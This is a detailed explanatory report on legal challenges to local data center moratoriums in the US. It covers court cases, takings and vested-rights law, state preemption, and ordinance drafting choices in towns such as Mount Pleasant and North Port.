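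RCM Hill, which planned a 1,235 MW data center on more than 800 acres, sued in federal court 15 days later, seeking $100 million. In early June the commissioners unanimously rescinded the moratorium and adopted a checklist for developers. County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the commissioners court, told the Texas Tribune (2026) that he still considered the moratorium a success and thought the checklist was more legally defensible. RCM Hill dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. No judge ruled on whether the county had the power to impose the moratorium.

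Hood County, Texas, twice declined to adopt a moratorium because of the same doubts (Morton, 2026, *Siting and Land Use*). Developers also sued the county, arguing that two projects deserved automatic approval because it had missed a 30-day deadline for development plans. KTTZ (2026) reported in July that the court had rejected the claim after the defendants argued that the projects didn't meet the statute's definition of a development plan. It also reported that the companies intended to appeal.

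### Defects in how officials adopt a pause

A government with clear authority can still lose its moratorium by adopting it carelessly, for example in the wrong legal form. A South Carolina appeals court voided a moratorium on building permits in 1993 because the council had adopted it by motion instead of by ordinance. The reasoning is that zoning is set by ordinance, so suspending it requires another ordinance. Georgia's Supreme Court disagreed in 2001, and many Georgia counties have paused data centers by resolution, which is quicker.

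Officials can also lose a moratorium if they do nothing while it is in force. Minnesota's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a local government must act in good faith, study the problem promptly and then adopt rules without delay. Challengers also commonly cite poor public notice and missing or vague findings, the written reasons for acting. Bommarito examined 348 moratorium texts, covering energy projects as well as data centers, and found that only about one in five had the detailed findings courts expect.

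Imperial County, California, lost its moratorium because of its findings. The county supervisors adopted a 45-day pause in June 2026 and extended it in July by ten months and 15 days. During the pause, staff could process applications but not approve them, according to inewsource (2026). Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, the company behind a proposed center of nearly a million square feet, sued. Trellis' *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze* reported that the company's attorney called the pause a "manufactured emergency".

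Judge Jeffrey Jones ruled against the county on August 21. Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026) explains that California's statute requires two findings from supervisors: the public's health, safety or welfare faces a "current and immediate threat", and approving permits would bring that threat about. In the first ordinance, the supervisors found only that permits "may result" in development that conflicted with rules they were considering. In the extension, they changed "may" to "would" and added that staff would otherwise approve several pending applications.

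Jones accepted that approvals were imminent, but the county still lost because neither ordinance identified what harm the approvals would cause. A conflict with rules that don't exist yet isn't in itself a threat to health. Both ordinances referred to "concerns regarding adverse effects" near places such as homes and schools, without naming an effect.

The county might have won if its supervisors had stated facts showing how approvals would threaten the public. Jones wrote that if they had, he would not have reweighed those facts or decided whether they were true. He contrasted the case with one from Sutter County in 1997, where supervisors had found that development agreements were about to take effect and could transform the county before voters could act. For a data center, a comparable finding might be the expected noise at the nearest school or the shortfall in a particular water supply.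 By August 31, Imperial County (2026) was drafting a new moratorium to address the ruling.

The developer still could not begin construction after its victory. Jones declined to order the county to process the applications in a particular way. In a separate case brought by the city of Imperial and the Sierra Club, a second judge ruled that the county should have completed an environmental review of the whole project before approving a merger of the project's lots, according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026). Dodd (2026) reported in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* that, as of September 22, the county was still working on its new moratorium and the project still needed the review.

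Opponents elsewhere also use procedural claims to challenge approvals. Residents of Stokes County, North Carolina, sued over a rezoning for a data center, alleging that commissioners failed to notify all affected landowners and relied on false or incomplete claims about jobs and taxes (Inside Climate News, *In N.C., Stokes County Approves a Data Center Rezoning*). In Spartanburg, South Carolina, a state court put off deciding whether a contested project could go ahead (Morgan, 2026, *Judge punts decision on Spartanburg data center construction*). A judge in Sangamon County, Illinois, dismissed that county's first data center lawsuit before trial on November 6, citing the county board's authority over zoning (Raju, 2026, *Judge dismisses county’s first data center lawsuit*).

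### Chatham County, North Carolina

Chatham County's commissioners adopted a 12-month moratorium on February 11, 2026. Eco TIP West, a land developer that had spent $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center, sued in April. The company had a written zoning determination from October 2025 that its land allowed data processing by right. Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026) attacks the ordinance against each of the four statements that state law requires:

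- **Alternatives.** The county wrote that it had looked at alternatives "but found none". Eco TIP argues that it could have changed the approval process for data centers instead.
- **Approvals.** The statute permits moratoriums on development approvals, but the ordinance suspended "development regulation".
- **Length.** The county manager first suggested six to eight months, and commissioners settled on a year. Staff allotted four months to study and six to eight to amending the zoning code, which Eco TIP says takes less than 90 days.
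- **Actions.** Eco TIP says that staff had no idea what rules they would write. It adds that a county can't regulate electricity or water supply, the two main worries at the hearing.

Chatham County argues on its *Data Center Moratorium* page that large data centers can strain infrastructure, water and energy, and that officials need time to study standards before they permit any. That is a reasonable defense of the moratorium's length, since the legal minimum for amending a zoning code leaves little time for research. It also partly answers doubts about the county's powers, because the county lists noise and pollution among its concerns, and zoning can control where a noisy building goes regardless of who supplies its electricity. It doesn't make up for the thin statement on alternatives, which careful drafting would have avoided.

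Eco TIP also claimed a vested right to build under the earlier rules, and a state judge has since exempted it from the moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The threat of such suits can be enough to stop a moratorium. Forsyth County, North Carolina, rejected one in the last week of September after its attorney raised concerns about legal challenges (Laissle 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

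### When a pause becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment bars governments from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts apply this rule to some regulations as well as to seizures, and in 1987 the Supreme Court held that a government must pay even for a temporary taking. Landowners could then argue that if permanently banning all use of land is a taking, banning it for a year under a moratorium must be a temporary taking.

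The Supreme Court rejected the argument that a temporary moratorium automatically entitles landowners to compensation by six votes to three in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had halted development near Lake Tahoe for about 32 months while it wrote a land-use plan. The landowners wanted the Court to consider only the months when they could not build. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that courts must consider the property over its whole life, including the years after the moratorium ends. He also worried that requiring payment for every delay would force governments to stop ordinary planning or rush it.

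A temporary moratorium is therefore not automatically a taking, but it can be one. Courts decide case by case, using three factors from *Penn Central* (1978):

- how much the rule costs the owner
- how far it upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested
- what kind of government action it is, such as a general planning measure or a restriction aimed at one parcel

The longer a moratorium lasts, the more it lowers the present value of the land. Suppose a site will be worth $80 million once the owner may build, and the owner discounts future money at 8 percent a year. A one-year wait lowers the site's present value to about $74 million, a loss of 7 percent. The loss is 14 percent after two years and 21 percent after three. Owners rarely win *Penn Central* claims, and even the three-year figure is far from a total loss. But each extension adds to the loss and makes it harder for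 officials to argue that the pause is temporary, especially if they have not produced a study. The Court in *Tahoe-Sierra* suggested that moratoriums longer than a year may deserve "special skepticism", though it set no limit and upheld 32 months.

Developers reply that delay can cost them much more than interest payments. RCM Hill had agreed to pay roughly $100,000 an acre for Hill County land, most of which the county appraised at $7,100 an acre as farmland. The developer argued that the moratorium eliminated the only use that justified the price. It also had a place in a one-time study by the Texas grid operator, which required developers to attest by July 10 that they held every discretionary approval they needed. RCM Hill claimed that missing that date would delay the project by a year or more, and that investors had already lost interest.

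Under the reasoning of *Tahoe-Sierra*, the county could have answered that the land would regain its development value when the moratorium ended. The lost place on the grid would be harder to answer, because losing it can turn a short moratorium into a much longer delay. RCM Hill also had contracts to buy the land but did not yet own it, so it would have had to show what property the county had taken. A federal judge in Tennessee has already dismissed one developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about what property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The judge left the developer free to sue again.

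### Claims of unfair targeting

Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* reports that several developers claim in federal lawsuits that moratoriums expressly target them and violate their right to due process. These claims are hard to win against a moratorium that covers a whole kind of development, because a court asks only whether officials had a rational basis for it. Data centers use electricity and cooling water, make noise and run backup generators, which gives officials an obvious reason to treat them differently from warehouses.

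The developer's case is stronger if a county approves one data center and then adopts a moratorium as soon as a second company applies. The Supreme Court has allowed a single owner to sue a government for treating that owner differently from a similar neighbor without a rational reason. Evidence that officials acted to stop one unpopular project would help such a claim. This is awkward for officials, because they often learn of a gap in their rules from a specific proposal. They can reduce the risk by applying the moratorium across their whole territory and basing the findings on data centers in general. In Imperial County, the developer argued that the moratorium improperly targeted its project, but Jones did not need to decide the point.

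### When the state takes the power back

A state legislature can also preempt local moratoriums, even in a home-rule state. West Virginia did so for data centers in 2025. Its law bars counties and cities from limiting the creation, development or operation of any "high impact" data center that the state certifies. It overrides local zoning, noise rules and building permits, though the state building code still applies. The legislature did not replace the local rules with comprehensive state standards for noise or water, and by late 2025 some legislators were planning bills to restore local control. As of April 2026, no other state had preempted local control of data centers as broadly.

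A New Hampshire bill would repeal the state's moratorium statute, which would affect every kind of development. In 2026, the state considered a later, milder bill to limit rules that towns write specifically for data centers. Florida's Senate Bill 180, a 2025 hurricane recovery law, restricts moratoriums.

At least five states (Arizona, Arkansas, Montana, Oklahoma and Utah) limit local rules on cryptocurrency mining. Their laws typically forbid requirements for crypto mines that don't also apply to data centers generally, so a pause on crypto mines alone is especially vulnerable to a legal challenge there. Legislatures that want to restrict local pauses on data centers could also follow energy law. Illinois bans local moratoriums on commercial wind and solar projects in farming and industrial districts, and Michigan lets counties and townships keep control over renewable energy sites only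 if their rules meet state standards. No state had applied Michigan's approach to data centers by April.

Other bills would give communities more leverage. Michigan legislators have proposed barring local site plan approvals and utility connections until a data center operator signs a binding agreement on issues such as hiring, water use and infrastructure costs, according to WilmerHale. New York's statewide pause, which Governor Kathy Hochul ordered in July, works through state environmental permits, so it doesn't depend on a town's zoning power.

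## Writing the ordinance: Mount Pleasant, South Carolina, and the choices it faced

Mount Pleasant, a suburb of Charleston, had no zoning rule against data centers in the summer of 2026. Charleston City Paper reported that the town's existing guidelines could allow some in light industrial and economic development districts without further public input.

The town's planning commission recommended a 120-day pause at the end of August, as WTMA's *Mt. Pleasant Planning Commission recommends 120 day data center moratorium* (2026) reported, and the council scheduled the first reading for September 8. The proposal cited noise and heavy demand for water and electricity. During the pause, staff would study environmental effects and decide what restrictions the town needed, while avoiding unintended limits on the smaller data facilities that ordinary businesses run. On October 5, WTMA's *Mount Pleasant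 committee revisits data center issues as moratorium advances* (2026) reported that the town had taken steps toward a pause and that a committee would discuss the issue again that day. That wording suggests the moratorium was not yet in force five weeks after the recommendation.

The moratorium lasts 120 days, and only permanent rules can keep hyperscale data centers out after that. Mayor Will Haynie had already told the council that they "are not going to be coming to Mount Pleasant" and that the moratorium would make sure of it. A developer who sued could quote him as evidence that the town had made up its mind before studying anything.

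Mount Pleasant had many nearby examples to copy. In *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail*, OToole (2026) counted 13 South Carolina counties that had enacted moratoriums since January, six of them in September. A resolution for a statewide pause, the South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 5286* (2026), went to a House committee. But copying an ordinance risked copying its flaws. Soon after Clarendon County adopted a six-month pause, environmental advocates asked it to close a loophole, according to The Sumter Item's *State advocates welcome new data center moratorium in Clarendon* (2026). Mount Pleasant's council had once voted down a 120-day moratorium on residential building permits. Many of the proposal's details were still undecided when the meeting began, according to Charleston City Paper.

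### Defining a data center

Most moratoriums might not define what they prohibit. Of the 348 texts that Bommarito analyzed for Moratorium Nation, 58.9 percent named data centers, batteries or another use without defining it. A developer can then argue that a "colocation center" or "server farm" isn't a data center, and a landowner can argue that the term is too vague to enforce.

These percentages are rough. The dataset's *Codebook* explains that the 348 are the texts a language model extracted with a confidence score of at least 0.4, which is a low bar. Some are meeting minutes or motions, which can leave out a definition that the full ordinance contains. The 348 texts also outnumber the 222 moratoriums in the April inventory, so some moratoriums probably appear more than once.

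About a fifth of the texts describe what the facility does. This works for most places, but the wording can leave out some data centers. Charlotte's zoning code, for example, describes a facility "accessed only by employees" that houses computer systems, according to the City of Charlotte. The operator of a colocation center, where client companies send technicians to work on their own servers, could argue that the definition doesn't cover it. Another 14 percent of texts group data centers with related uses such as cryptocurrency mining, which makes relabeling harder but also covers more businesses. Two Ohio communities instead cite a federal industry code. Staff can apply a code easily, but a company may dispute which code fits it.

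Mount Pleasant wants to spare small businesses, and it can do so mostly through how it defines a data center. A draft ordinance in Savannah, Georgia, covers only facilities whose "primary purpose" is housing computers and related equipment. The copy on the city's agenda site still has blanks for the date and signatures. Lakeland, Florida, exempts server rooms that support a business's main work, so a hospital can add storage for its medical records. Either approach would protect a Mount Pleasant law firm's server room, whatever its size.

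### Setting a size threshold

A size threshold determines whether a small commercial data center must wait along with a huge one. REBIC (2026), a real estate industry group in the Charlotte region, complains that people use the same term for a 30,000-square-foot facility inside an office building and a 3-million-square-foot campus on farmland. A threshold can let the first go ahead while officials study the second. Developers can also design around a threshold, for example by planning a building of 4,999 square feet where the limit is 5,000.

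A moratorium without a size threshold can lose political support, as happened in Lakeland. Its commissioners voted 4–3 on August 3 for a one-year moratorium on data centers of any size. All three dissenters said at the meeting that they supported a pause but thought this one was too broad, LkldNow (2026) reported. One of them, Stephanie Madden, argued that a small data center in an old warehouse might bring fewer trucks than another distribution center. The city attorney replied that the existing code gave staff no clear basis for approving a small commercial data center and rejecting a larger one. Lakeland's 50 MW figure applies only to businesses other than data centers.

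Mattoon, Illinois, uses area instead of power, and its moratorium covers developments larger than 21,780 square feet, or half an acre, according to the City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Area is easy to check on a site plan, but it's a poor guide to electricity use. Central Pines Regional Council (2026), a planning body in North Carolina, notes that AI computing centers can be smaller in square footage but dense in computing, with heavier cooling needs and power use that rises and falls quickly. A power threshold better addresses concerns about the grid, but staff must then rely on the developer's engineering documents.

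A hypothetical new data center of 8 MW and 60,000 square feet that serves outside customers shows how the rules differ. Lakeland would stop it because it is a data center, and Mattoon because it is nearly three times the city's size limit. Savannah would let the developer apply because the project is below 10 MW. A denser building of 12 MW and 20,000 square feet would exceed Savannah's power limit but could fall within Mattoon's size limit.

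| Hypothetical project | Savannah (draft) | Lakeland | Mattoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| New building, 8 MW, 60,000 sq ft | Allowed to apply | Stopped | Stopped |
| New building, 12 MW, 20,000 sq ft | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed to apply, if the limit means floor area |
| 8 MW in 60,000 sq ft of an existing 250,000 sq ft warehouse | Probably stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Hospital's own server room, 1 MW, 5,000 sq ft | Allowed to apply | Allowed to apply | Allowed to apply |

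Savannah's draft could still delay the 8 MW building. To prevent developers from splitting up projects, it adds together the capacity of data centers that stand within 1,000 feet of each other, share infrastructure or have a common owner. If an unrelated company already ran a 2 MW center across the road, the two would add up to 10 MW, and the new one would have to wait.

The warehouse entry is marked "probably" because the draft contradicts itself. It freezes conversions of buildings of 200,000 square feet or more "regardless of Electrical Capacity", but the same section later exempts all data centers under 10 MW. The city's findings and definitions support the stricter reading, so a court would likely accept it. A developer with an 8 MW conversion could still sue over the contradiction, which a few words in the exemption would fix.

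### Choosing which approvals to freeze

An ordinance can stop staff from accepting applications, processing them, approving them, or all three. Savannah's draft stops all three, Lakeland stops acceptance and review, and Mattoon's notice mentions only acceptance. Refusing applications prevents a backlog that the council would have to deal with when the pause ends. Letting staff process them, as Imperial County did, lets officials learn from a real project and delays the developer less, but it can make approval look imminent.

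The permits a moratorium lists matter as much as the verb it uses. Many North Carolina moratoriums stop officials from accepting or approving rezonings and special-use permits, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. In Mount Pleasant, freezing only those would miss the data centers that worry the town most, which are allowed by right and need neither. The town would also have to freeze site plans and building permits. Only about a fifth of the texts in Moratorium Nation name building permits, though another 22 percent suspend all approvals for data centers.

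A company moving into an existing building may need even fewer permits. Clarendon County's *Potential Data Center* (2026) reports that a data center company had approached the local electric cooperative about using its building in an industrial park. A pause limited to new construction would not stop such a project. Savannah's draft covers this case by including change-of-occupancy permits, which an owner needs to change how a building is used.

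A government that owns its utility can also control who gets connected. Nearly 70 percent of Lakeland Electric's service area lies outside the city limits, where Lakeland has no zoning power, so the moratorium also covers outside projects that would use city utilities. Mattoon instead uses its zoning authority, which covers land up to 1.5 miles outside the city.

A moratorium can also freeze too much. WNKY's *Cave City approves one-year moratorium with second reading* describes a Kentucky ordinance that halts "discussions and consideration" of zoning changes related to data centers for a year. If the ordinance uses those words, it could hinder the council's own work on new rules. Cave City held its two readings on a Monday and the following Wednesday, and the second meeting lasted under three minutes. That left almost no time for developers to file between the votes, but also almost none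 for residents to read the text.

State deadlines for deciding on permits can keep running during a pause unless the ordinance suspends them and state law allows it to. Only 4.3 percent of the texts suspend them. The omission may go unnoticed until a developer claims automatic approval because a deadline passed. Developers in Hood County, Texas, tried this unsuccessfully.

### Exemptions

Of the texts, 77.3 percent contain no exemptions. Without them, an ordinance can leave people unsure whether an operating data center may replace its equipment or a half-finished one may open. After York County, South Carolina, adopted a nine-month moratorium, a television station had to ask the county what it meant for projects under construction, according to WSOC-TV's *How a nine-month data center moratorium in SC impacts projects under construction* (2026). The usual remedy is a sentence protecting existing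 operations and approved projects. Applications filed before the pause are a harder problem, and only 7.2 percent of the texts deal with them.

Whether to let existing data centers expand is a harder decision. Lakeland forbids expansion during its moratorium, which prevents a company from building a large center as an "addition". But the city utility's managers knew of only one data center customer, using less than half a megawatt. Doubling that center's use would hardly strain the utility, whose largest single-meter customer, a Publix complex, uses about 18 MW. Savannah's draft generally lets a small center grow until it reaches 10 MW if it isn't in a converted warehouse.

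Some ordinances also let an owner ask for relief in an individual case. This can help a government avoid an expensive lawsuit over an unusual hardship, but vague standards invite claims of favoritism. New Orleans charges $1,000 for an appeal, judges it by six written standards and allows 120 days for a decision, which is as long as Mount Pleasant's entire pause. Under Savannah's draft, an owner could hardly ever win relief, because the owner must prove, among other things, that refusal would destroy all economically viable use of the property. To do so, an applicant would have to disprove the draft's own finding that owners keep all such uses during the moratorium.

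### How long the pause should last

Mount Pleasant's 120-day moratorium is short. Among the 154 texts that give a length in numbers, the median is 365 days and the middle half run from 182 to 365. Spartanburg County's council gave initial approval to a year, according to Blythewood Online's *SC counties are enacting data center moratoriums* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends at least 180 days, so that officials have time to notify residents and hear from them.

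A short pause costs landowners less, is easier to defend in court and gives staff a reason to start work immediately. Some people see any pause as a sign that a city is closed to business. When Lansing, Michigan, adopted a 182-day moratorium in July, a pipefitters' union representative said it felt like "you're just unwilling to hear any new ideas", according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026).

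But permanent rules take time to adopt. Mount Pleasant's moratorium alone had taken five weeks to move from the planning commission toward enactment. If zoning rules take at least that long, staff would have at most 85 of the 120 days to study data centers and write a draft. Charlotte ran into this problem three months into its five-month pause, when the city's task force asked for more time to gather public comments, consult state agencies and study other cities' policies, according to WSOC-TV's *Committee recommends longer pause on Charlotte data center approvals*. By the time the council voted for the extension, members were mainly waiting for the state to act, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). Because the city couldn't control when the state would act, a longer first term might only have postponed the extension.

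Bommarito considers extensions the most legally vulnerable stage of a moratorium, so a short first term is not always safer. Mount Pleasant could defend 120 days more easily if it had a calendar showing when staff would finish the study, the commission would meet and the council would vote.

### Findings that match the rules

A quarter of the texts contain no findings, and another fifth have only minimal ones. Nearly two-thirds state an intent to study the subject, but only about a third identify a gap in the existing rules. Such a gap is probably Mount Pleasant's best argument. The town could name the districts where data centers might be built without a public hearing and list the noise and water standards that its code lacks.

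Savannah's draft has more than two dozen findings, covering noise, generators, water and construction traffic. It names specific harms, which avoids the mistake that caused Imperial County's moratorium to fail. It also refers to utility reports and infrastructure assessments but gives no figures from them, so the city would need to produce those documents if someone sued.

Detailed findings also give opponents more to check. According to the draft, many large-scale data centers, which it defines as those of 10 MW or more, use "millions of gallons" of water a day. Moratorium Nation gives a figure of 300,000 to 500,000 gallons a day for a large facility, and millions only for hyperscale campuses. A developer proposing 12 MW could fairly object that the finding doesn't apply to its project. Local facts are harder to dismiss. In Lakeland, for example, utility managers told commissioners that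 no new customer had ever requested 50 or 100 MW at once, and that they needed policies on who pays if a project falls through.

### The end date and extensions

A moratorium's length in days doesn't determine when it ends unless the ordinance also fixes the starting point. Mount Pleasant's 120 days would end on January 6, 2027, if the town counted from the scheduled first reading, but later if it counted from final adoption. Stating the end date in the ordinance avoids disputes over which starting point applies.

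Savannah's draft sets a term of 155 days from adoption and the mayor's signature. The council may extend it once, by up to 60 days, if it finds that the study is unfinished and the pause is still necessary. The total can't exceed 215 days, not counting any time when a court order blocks the moratorium. The limit gives landowners a date they can plan around, but it creates a risk for the city. If staff finish late, the pause lapses automatically and developers can then file under the old rules.

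Mattoon made the opposite choice. Its moratorium renews every year until the council acts to change or end it, so it can't lapse by accident. But the council doesn't have to explain each year what the study has found, and the city will have more trouble convincing a judge that the pause is temporary. About 8 percent of the texts in Moratorium Nation have no stated end.

Chatham County, North Carolina, used a third design, which appears in 13.5 percent of the texts. Its moratorium ends on a fixed date or when new zoning rules take effect, whichever comes first. Bommarito finds that courts have upheld this form most often. Landowners don't have to wait for the fixed date if officials finish the rules early, though officials may still finish late.

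## When a project has already applied: North Port, Florida

North Port, a fast-growing city in southwest Florida, began debating a data center moratorium one day after a developer applied to build there. The City of North Port's *Data Center Application Info* dates the application to the evening of July 20, 2026. The applicant, North Port Holdings 300 LLC, proposes seven buildings totaling 896,000 square feet, including about 123,200 square feet of offices, on private land north of Interstate 75. They would be part of Deep Park, a 282-acre plan that also includes housing and shops. The city has set aside the area for commercial and industrial jobs since 2002, but its development code has no standards for data centers.

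The project's electricity use is less certain. Suncoast Searchlight's *Seven hours, 400 comments, packed City Hall* gives an estimate of 50 MW, which Commissioner David Duval called roughly enough for every home in the city. But the company's filings at the end of August still gave no definite figure, according to Doleatto's *New North Port Data Center Filings Detail Water Use, Wetland Impacts* (2026).

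### The first vote

On July 21, all five commissioners voted to schedule a decision on an 18-month moratorium that would cover applications already submitted, according to Lechtenstein's *North Port headed towards data center moratorium* (2026). The city would not name the project or the developer, citing Florida's public records exemption. All thirteen residents who spoke in person opposed data centers.

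The commissioners disagreed about how long the pause should last and what to do first. Demetrius Petrow wanted 18 months because the city code did not define a large data center, according to WGCU's *North Port City Commissioners to continue talks regarding data center moratorium* (2026). Vice Mayor Barbara Langdon preferred six months and worried about accidentally blocking projects that would benefit residents. She won a 3–2 vote for a public workshop. Phil Stokes objected that the city couldn't usefully debate noise or water until it knew what the applicant planned to build. Langdon then cast the only vote against hurrying the ordinance to an August meeting because she saw no reason to rush when "the moratorium is already retroactive."

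### The hearing of August 31

Hundreds of people came to the next hearing, and the vote came nearly seven hours after the first public comment. Suncoast Searchlight reported that the commission received more than 400 comments. *In North Port, hundreds protest data centers* (Bookstein, 2026) reported a crowd of more than 400 and "over 180 comments and voicemails", many apparently read from the same script.

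The two reporters may have counted different things. North Port lets people speak in person for up to three minutes, plays every voicemail aloud and has the city clerk read out comments submitted online. Bookstein's 180 could be only the comments sent in, with the speakers making up the rest of the 400. That is possible, but 400 comments in seven hours would leave only about a minute for each. Suncoast Searchlight's figure might also include comments that nobody read out, or it might have been confused with the size of the crowd. Both reports support a total of at least 180.

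Opponents dominated the public comments. Suncoast Searchlight counted three comments in favor of the data center, only one of them made in person. The crowd booed that speaker, John Krebsbach, who had asked the city to consider the property tax revenue. Some other speakers took a middle position and asked for enforceable limits on noise and resource use.

Minutes into the meeting, the developer resubmitted its plan online. Suncoast Searchlight reported that the city had previously rejected the application, but the city's own page describes a staff review that found "insufficiencies" for the applicant to correct. City Attorney Michael Fuino warned that banning a project already in the application process could lead to a long and expensive lawsuit that the city would struggle to win, because applicants ordinarily get a chance to fix problems that staff find in their plans (Doleatto, 2026, *North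 Port Advances 18-Month Data Center Moratorium*).

### What the exception allows

The commission voted 4–1 to advance the 18-month moratorium with an exception for the pending project. According to Doleatto, staff could keep reviewing the plans and the developer could keep correcting them, but the city would have to withhold final approval until the moratorium ended. New applications would have to wait entirely. Suncoast Searchlight doesn't explain the exception's limits, so its report could be read to mean that the project may go ahead.

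Petrow voted no because he wanted to stop the processing and review as well, so the 4–1 vote doesn't show that any commissioner supported the project or opposed a pause.

Continuing the review lets the city learn about the project it is writing rules for, which was Stokes' concern in July. The August 31 filing estimated average drinking-water demand at 15,500 gallons a day and proposed destroying about 4.14 acres of wetlands. It did not identify the cooling system, so officials couldn't tell whether the water estimate included cooling. On September 3, the city held Langdon's workshop, with presentations from the electric company, the regional water supplier and an industry group. Environmental regulators and consultants couldn't attend or did not respond to the invitation.

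The arrangement could become harder to maintain once the application is complete. Florida law generally gives a city 120 days from that point to decide, or 180 days if the decision requires a public hearing, unless the applicant agrees to more time. A developer that completed its application early could argue that the city had to approve or deny the project long before the 18-month moratorium ended.

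Commissioners scheduled the second and final vote for September 22. The city's page lists a data center discussion nearly three hours into that meeting but doesn't give the result, so anyone relying on the moratorium would need to check the minutes or the recording. The same page, which the city updated after the meeting, shows that the developer still has to correct deficiencies in the application.

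### When a developer's rights vest

Fuino's warning concerned the developer's right to a fair review. A vested right is stronger, because it lets a developer build under the rules in force at an earlier date even if the city has since changed them. States disagree about what a developer must do to get one:

| State | What generally protects a project from new rules |
|---|---|
| Washington | A complete application for a building permit or subdivision |
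| Texas | The first permit application for the project |
| North Carolina | A complete application, after which the applicant may choose the old or new rules |
| Florida | Major spending or commitments in good-faith reliance on a government action |
| California | A building permit, plus substantial work and spending in good-faith reliance on it |

California's rule can be harsh on developers. In *Avco* (1976), the state's Supreme Court ruled against one that had spent more than $2 million on a coastal subdivision but had no building permits. California developers can get earlier protection by negotiating a development agreement or getting a special kind of subdivision map approved.

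In North Carolina, a moratorium can delay an application without changing the rules that apply to it. A developer that filed a complete application before the pause may choose the old rules when processing resumes. A county could therefore spend a year writing noise limits that don't bind the project that prompted them. State law also exempts some projects from the pause, including those with a valid building permit.

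Florida's rule is better for North Port. Filing a plan doesn't normally create a vested right, and neither does buying land because of its existing zoning. Doleatto found that the company had bought dozens of parcels in the county in November 2022 for $1.74 million. To claim a vested right, the company would need to show that the city later did something, such as issue a permit, and that the company spent heavily in reliance on it. Bookstein reported that the developer would have to meet the city's new rules on water, power and noise before final approval. Florida's vesting law would probably allow that, provided the city didn't delay the application in bad faith just to change the rules.

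A Florida city can also sometimes refuse a permit because of a zoning change it hasn't finished adopting. In *Smith v. City of Clearwater* (1980), a state appeals court explained that officials must already be making "active and documented" efforts toward the change.

North Port's dates make that argument difficult. The developer filed on July 20, one day before the commission's first vote, and resubmitted on August 31. If the August plan was a new application, the city could say its moratorium was already pending. If it corrected the July plan, the city would need records showing that staff were working on a moratorium before July 21. The city's page describes the project as a single application received on July 20, which helps the developer.

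### Why announcing a pause can bring in applications

A council usually has to announce a moratorium before it can adopt one. North Port's final vote was scheduled for 63 days after the July vote. In Washington or Texas, a developer could file an application during such a gap and keep the old rules. Proposing a moratorium can therefore lead to more of the projects it is meant to hold back, because even someone with no firm plan to build might file. An application costs little compared with the value of a site where a data center is still legal.

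North Port's developer may have filed on July 20 to get its application in before a pause could take effect. Sarasota County, which surrounds the city, had frozen data center applications a couple of weeks earlier. But large site plans take time to prepare, and the company may have intended to file that week anyway.

A local government can limit a rush of applications by requiring them to be complete, so that a developer can't reserve its place with a sketch. It can also set a cutoff earlier than the day the moratorium takes effect. Citrus County, Florida, planned to exempt a rezoning request that the Deltona Corporation filed before commissioners began discussing a pause, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Citrus County moves toward data center pause as concerns grow*. That cutoff protects owners who couldn't have known about the moratorium, but doesn't help those who filed because of it. Deltona's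 request covers nearly 800 acres near an industrial park, though nobody has publicly announced a data center there.

Some ordinances expressly freeze pending applications. One county's text, printed in *Regular Meeting Jul 08 2026 Agenda* (2026), bars officials from accepting, reviewing, processing or approving applications, including those filed before it takes effect. It also puts owners "on notice" that the county may regulate or prohibit data centers. The notice makes it harder for an owner to claim later that it spent money in good faith, relying on the old rules.

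A county can avoid most of these problems by acting before anyone applies. A letter published by Putnam County (2026) urges its commissioners to do so and lists Clay, Nassau and Citrus counties as having already adopted moratoriums.

### Senate Bill 180 and the hurricane clause

A state hurricane law may threaten North Port's moratorium more than the developer's vested rights do. As enacted in 2025, Senate Bill 180 restricts local governments in the disaster areas of hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton until October 1, 2027. It forbids moratoriums on building or rebuilding on property that the storms damaged. It also forbids "more restrictive or burdensome" changes to comprehensive plans, land development rules and approval procedures, even for property the storms didn't damage. A local rule that violates the law is void from the start, and residents and business owners can sue.

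North Port tried to comply by adding a clause that exempts construction and redevelopment on property affected by the three hurricanes. At the hearing, Duval asked Fuino whether the exemption would cover the pending data center, and Fuino said he did not know. "How can we vote on this moratorium and not know whether this exemption applies?" Duval asked. Suncoast Searchlight describes the clause as covering any property "impacted" by the storms, which may be broader than the "damaged" property in the state law. If the ordinance itself uses "impacted", a developer could argue that flooding or fallen trees on vacant land are enough for an exemption.

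Even a well-written exemption would address only part of the law. A developer could argue that an 18-month freeze is a more burdensome approval procedure, which the state forbids on undamaged land too. The city could reply that legislators addressed moratoriums separately and banned them only for damaged property, so they must have meant to allow others. The city's reading explains why the law has a separate moratorium ban, but the developer's fits the broad wording about procedures. Local governments challenged Senate Bill 180 in court in 2025, and legislators have proposed narrowing it, so officials elsewhere in Florida need to check the current text before copying North Port's clause.

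An 18-month pause from September 22, 2026, would end in March 2028, almost six months after Senate Bill 180's restrictions are due to expire. North Port could use those last months to adopt stricter permanent rules. Langdon's six-month pause would have ended in March 2027, while the restrictions still applied.

But a longer pause adds another legal risk under Florida's Bert Harris Act, which lets owners seek compensation when a government rule unfairly burdens their property, even if the burden falls short of a taking under the Constitution. The act generally excludes temporary effects, but a restriction on development that lasts more than a year can qualify. Pasco County's one-year moratorium stays within that limit unless commissioners extend it, while North Port's would exceed it by six months.

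### Senate Bill 484 and local authority

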